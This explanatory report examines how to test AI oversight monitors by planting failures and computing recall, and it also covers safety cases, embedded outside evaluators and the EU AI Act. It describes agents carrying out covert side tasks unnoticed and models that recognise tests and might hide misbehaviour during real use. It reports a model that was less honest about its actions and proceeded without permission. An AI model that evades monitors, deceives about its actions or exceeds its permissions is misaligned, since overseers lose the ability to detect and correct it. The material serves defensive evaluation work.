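A monitor that should work in theory may still miss failures, so the engineers should plant some and count how many it catches. If its true recall, the share of failures it catches, were only 99%, the chance of it catching all of 299 planted failures would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If it does catch all 299, the engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its recall exceeds 99%.

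| Recall to demonstrate | Planted failures needed if the monitor misses none | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If the check misses nothing in the test, the number of test cases needed is about 3 divided by the miss rate that the engineers want to rule out. Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions could not have supported a claimed catch rate above about 94%, even if the company's check had caught all of them.

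Before the test, the engineers have to fix its size and the number of misses they will accept. If the monitor misses failure number 120 and they repair the monitor, they must start counting again, preferably with new failures. They should expect good monitors to fail the test often. A monitor with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 failures, so a team that needs to demonstrate 99% recall should plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

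A total of 300 can also hide weak spots. If the engineers divide the failures equally among four kinds of harm and the monitor catches them all, they can claim 99% for that mixture but only about 96% for any one kind. The claim is weaker still if the 300 are near-copies, such as 30 small variations on each of 10 scripts. If the monitor always treats the variations on a script alike, the engineers have in effect run only 10 tests, which support a claim of 74%.

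False alarms need a separate test. A monitor that flags none of 299 ordinary commands could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 1%, or about four false alarms in a morning of 400 commands. Fortunately, ordinary commands are much easier to collect than planted failures.

METR built a small prototype of such a test. It gave agents a software task and a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security flaw, and told the monitor only about the software task. It set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. On average, monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks when they saw only its actions and outputs, and 80% when they also saw its reasoning. METR's summary reports a gain of more than 50 percentage points from seeing the reasoning, which doesn't match these figures. The prototype had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, so it is better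 evidence of how monitors fail than of how often they fail.

One agent's official task was to get a password out of another model, but it also had to copy a certain phrase into a file. It tried the phrase as a password, then wrote it in the file as a candidate. None of the monitors found this very suspicious. Other monitors noticed odd behaviour but explained it away, as OpenAI staff did in June 2026. For each failure a monitor misses, engineers should record whether it didn't notice the behaviour or noticed it and explained it away. More information might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

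The people who answer the monitor's alarms need testing too, because an alarm doesn't stop anything if nobody answers it. But three engineers who receive 300 fake emergencies will soon assume that every emergency is fake. Twenty surprise drills, all answered in time, would only support the claim that the engineers answer at least 86% of alarms in time, which is a reason to have a program stop the fastest and worst harms.

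### When a perfect score misleads

The arithmetic is valid only if the planted failures are a random sample of the real ones, which they never quite are, because people can plant only the failures they think of. Suppose four in five real failures resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 99.5% of those but only 40% of the others. Its recall on real failures is then 88%. Planting another thousand failures of the familiar kind would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong figure of 99.5%. Auditing games have the same limitation, since the investigators face problems that somebody chose to build.

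METR's agents, for instance, rarely attempted anything subtle. Nobody had trained them to hide side tasks, and many acted so suspiciously that a monitor had little to work out. METR warns that its results may not carry over to agents that use better strategies more consistently.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. In o3 and newer models, reasoning about such features of their situation increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve their abilities.

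How much it matters whether the agent recognizes a test depends on how the engineers plant the failures. If they insert a dangerous command into a recorded session, much as Anthropic did in its permission experiment, it makes no difference, because the agent isn't choosing anything. But this tests the monitor only on failures that people wrote, and a monitor that is itself an AI model might notice that the session looks artificial.

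The engineers could instead give the agent a reason or an instruction to misbehave and let it choose how. This produces failures closer to those the agent would produce unprompted, provided that it doesn't realize it is being tested. If it does, it might misbehave openly in tests but hide its misbehavior in real use. The monitor would then catch 300 out of 300 test failures whether it could detect most of the hidden failures or none of them, so the engineers couldn't learn from the result how well it detects hidden ones.

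Using both methods is better than using either alone. It also helps to copy real incidents closely and to have people who didn't build the monitor write some of the failures. None of this replaces checking real sessions. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automated screen for further review. Its most advanced training runs and employees' coding agents skip the screen and always get the further review. At a 5% sampling rate, the screen would have to miss 14 failures before the sample was more likely than not to include one. The sample can therefore reveal a kind of failure that the screen repeatedly misses, but it is unlikely to catch a rare disaster.

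### After every change

All these results apply to one combination of model, tools, permissions and monitor. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor in several tests, so a recall figure measured on the old model would probably have been too high for the new one. OpenAI now measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and then by customers.

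A newer model can also behave worse. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without asking permission. If it had been released, a customer who had tested the older agent and accepted the update automatically would have had no warning of either change.

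The three engineers should therefore fix the model version in their settings and rerun the planted failures before they switch. Using 299 for each of the five pairs in the table would take 1,495 sessions, which a program can run overnight. They should hold back some of the failures each time, because if a team repairs its monitor after every miss and then reuses the same test, it is mostly measuring whether the monitor catches the failures it was repaired to catch.

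Engineers cause some changes. For example, giving the agent access to the payment system creates new pairs of situations even though the model stays the same.

### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries already bring such evidence together in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument is specific to a context, a safety case for an agent in a test environment doesn't cover the same agent with a credential for live data.

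*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an example for AI. Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and people judge the arguments. The sketch asks a developer to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
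- That fraction won't drift above a limit, ε, during use.
- The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome as long as its error rate stays at or below ε.

A developer could measure the limit ε, but somebody still has to choose it. If the engineers' agent made a mistake in 0.1% of its commands and ran 400 commands each morning, they could expect a mistake every two or three mornings. They could accept this if the worst possible mistake were a failed test, but not if it were the loss of the live database. The claim about outcomes therefore depends on the permissions, guards and response times the engineers have set up, however good the training was.

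OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed contents under alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting faults in their tasks, and to keep written reasoning away from automated graders. Developers should also repeatedly attack their own isolated environments to find gaps. A live monitor with high recall should alert staff and automatically pause a run before it does harm, and developers should store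 transcripts where nobody can change them. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and stop work if that rate passes set thresholds.

These guidelines cover most of the six steps, and the tamper-proof record would fix a weakness that METR found in July's transcripts. But they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to employees' or customers' use of the finished model. The Indian Express's account also gives no figure for "high recall" or for the level of test recognition that should stop a run. Without such figures, one company's monitor could miss 1% of failures and another's 30%, and both companies could claim to follow the guidelines.

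OpenAI later suggested a limit on how difficult models may become to monitor. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants competing developers to adopt common rules, with the first check covering monitorability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each agreed capability level. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would show that it had met it.

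### Outside evaluators

A developer that writes its own safety case chooses which failures to plant and which results to mention. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

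Work by outside groups bears directly on whether OpenAI sees enough of its AI systems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside the company and investigate, among other questions, whether reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

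Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read many past transcripts and OpenAI's safety-case documents. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand, decides on any request for further access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, and it says this access is not comparable to employee-level access.

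Critics think this falls well short of the promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security or intellectual property and can choose which employees Apollo may talk to. In October, METR had said that outside experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

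Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce will report which requests the company refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right. Readers can at least judge whether the missing evidence would have mattered. Outside evaluators could add most by planting failures that the developer hasn't seen. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors once, and the two organizations have a preliminary agreement on a broader test.

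### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes related duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor operation. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers (the organisations that use the system) instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and how to collect and interpret the logs. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

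These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A coding agent that repairs a car rental company's booking system would probably not count as high-risk.

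The three articles also don't specify how well oversight must work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards: people can take over when the system fails, catch its individual errors, or work with it so well that together they do better than either alone. A company could meet the first standard and still miss most errors. The Act does require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But even two confirmations don't guarantee a particular recall, especially if both people see the same misleading evidence.

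Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act and under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet them. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight.

| Requirement or commitment | What it covers | Measurable threshold for overseers |
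|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Training by reinforcement learning | No published figure for recall |
| OpenAI's monitoring targets | Training, testing and use of its most capable models | Alert within 30 minutes, pause after another 30 unless staff clear the alarm |
| OpenAI's proposed shared check | Monitorability of future models | Left open |
| Embedded assessments | Selected models, runs and tests | Fixed periods of access, but no pass mark |
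| EU AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | High-risk systems | None for detection in general |

OpenAI's response times are the clearest measurable commitments in the table, but they are only targets. They are measured from when the monitor flags a problem, so a company can meet them all with a monitor that catches only half of all failures.

### What it costs to show more

Some reasons for showing overseers less are good. Reading everything takes computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. If the three engineers paid $1,000 a month to run their agent, monitoring at the same rate would add $200 a month. That is cheap compared with a 30-hour outage, but a company with millions of harmless sessions a day may decide the extra 20% isn't worth it.

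Logs also contain other people's private information. A full record of the agent's work on a booking system would include customers' names and licence numbers, which anyone with access could misuse. Storing the record where nobody can change it, as OpenAI recommends, makes it harder to remove a customer's details on request. Developers also have secrets to protect, because competitors could use raw chains of thought to train rival models, and every additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

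Evaluators also need to keep their planted failures secret from the developer. A developer that has seen them can tune its monitor to catch them, deliberately or by accident, and a perfect score is then weak evidence that the monitor works. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works only if it protects both sides' private information, and considers cryptographic methods and special hardware for doing so.

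The usual reply to these objections is that developers can grant detailed access while limiting who gets it and how they use it. For example, only a few approved Transluce staff will read raw chains of thought, for six weeks, on OpenAI's premises and equipment. The public will get a redacted report, while a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full one. An evaluator could similarly measure activations inside the developer's building without taking away a copy of the weights.

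This works only if the developer can't use the restrictions to keep out the people most likely to find a problem. The arrangement with OpenAI is weak in this respect because the company approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can appeal to the board's committee, which gives some protection, but the committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

The three engineers can do the same on a small scale. A program reads every command and shows them only the alarms. The complete log goes into storage that two of them have to open together after an incident, so customers' details stay out of sight on ordinary days. But the program has to check whether a volume is live before it lets the agent delete it, so it needs that information before any incident.
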